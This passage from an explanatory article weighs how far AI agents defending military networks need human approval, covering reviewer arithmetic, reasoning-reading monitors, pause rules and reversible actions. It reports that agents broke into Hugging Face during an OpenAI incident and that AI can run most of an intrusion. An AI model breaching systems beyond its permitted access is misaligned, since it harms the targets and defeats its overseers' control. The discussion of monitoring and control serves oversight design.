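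Supporters of faster automation reply that network defence can't wait for people. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the defence contractor Booz Allen calls on the United States to accelerate "machine-speed" defence because AI can now carry out most of an intrusion by itself. The company sells such services, but the AISI results support its premise about AI's abilities. OpenAI also concluded from its own incident that safeguards must work as fast as the agents they restrain.

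The speed of agents is a strong argument against approving every step. An agent that makes one tool call every three seconds makes 1,200 an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can handle 120 an hour, so each agent would need ten reviewers. But if only 1 call in 100 needs approval, the agent produces 12 requests an hour, and one reviewer can cover ten agents. Speed is a much weaker argument against requiring approval for those few calls. According to Booz Allen, even in attacks, people step in at critical decision points.

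Automated monitoring can cover many of the steps that agents take without human approval. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its monitors while it studied the incident. On a closed military network, the vendor can't see the reasoning, so the department would have to run the monitoring itself.

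OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That default suits a laboratory, where a pause delays work and costs money. If the Army pauses an agent that is defending a network, an intruder may have half an hour unopposed, so the Army would need people or simpler software ready to take over.

The agencies recommend classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. For Griffin, the Army could let an agent isolate a suspicious laptop for ten minutes without asking, but require a person's approval to extend the isolation or change the network's configuration. But if the agent cuts off an infantryman's radio link in combat, a risk that Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton said he would refuse, reconnecting it ten minutes later may be too late. The people who depend on a network therefore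 need a say, along with the people who run it, in which actions count as reversible.
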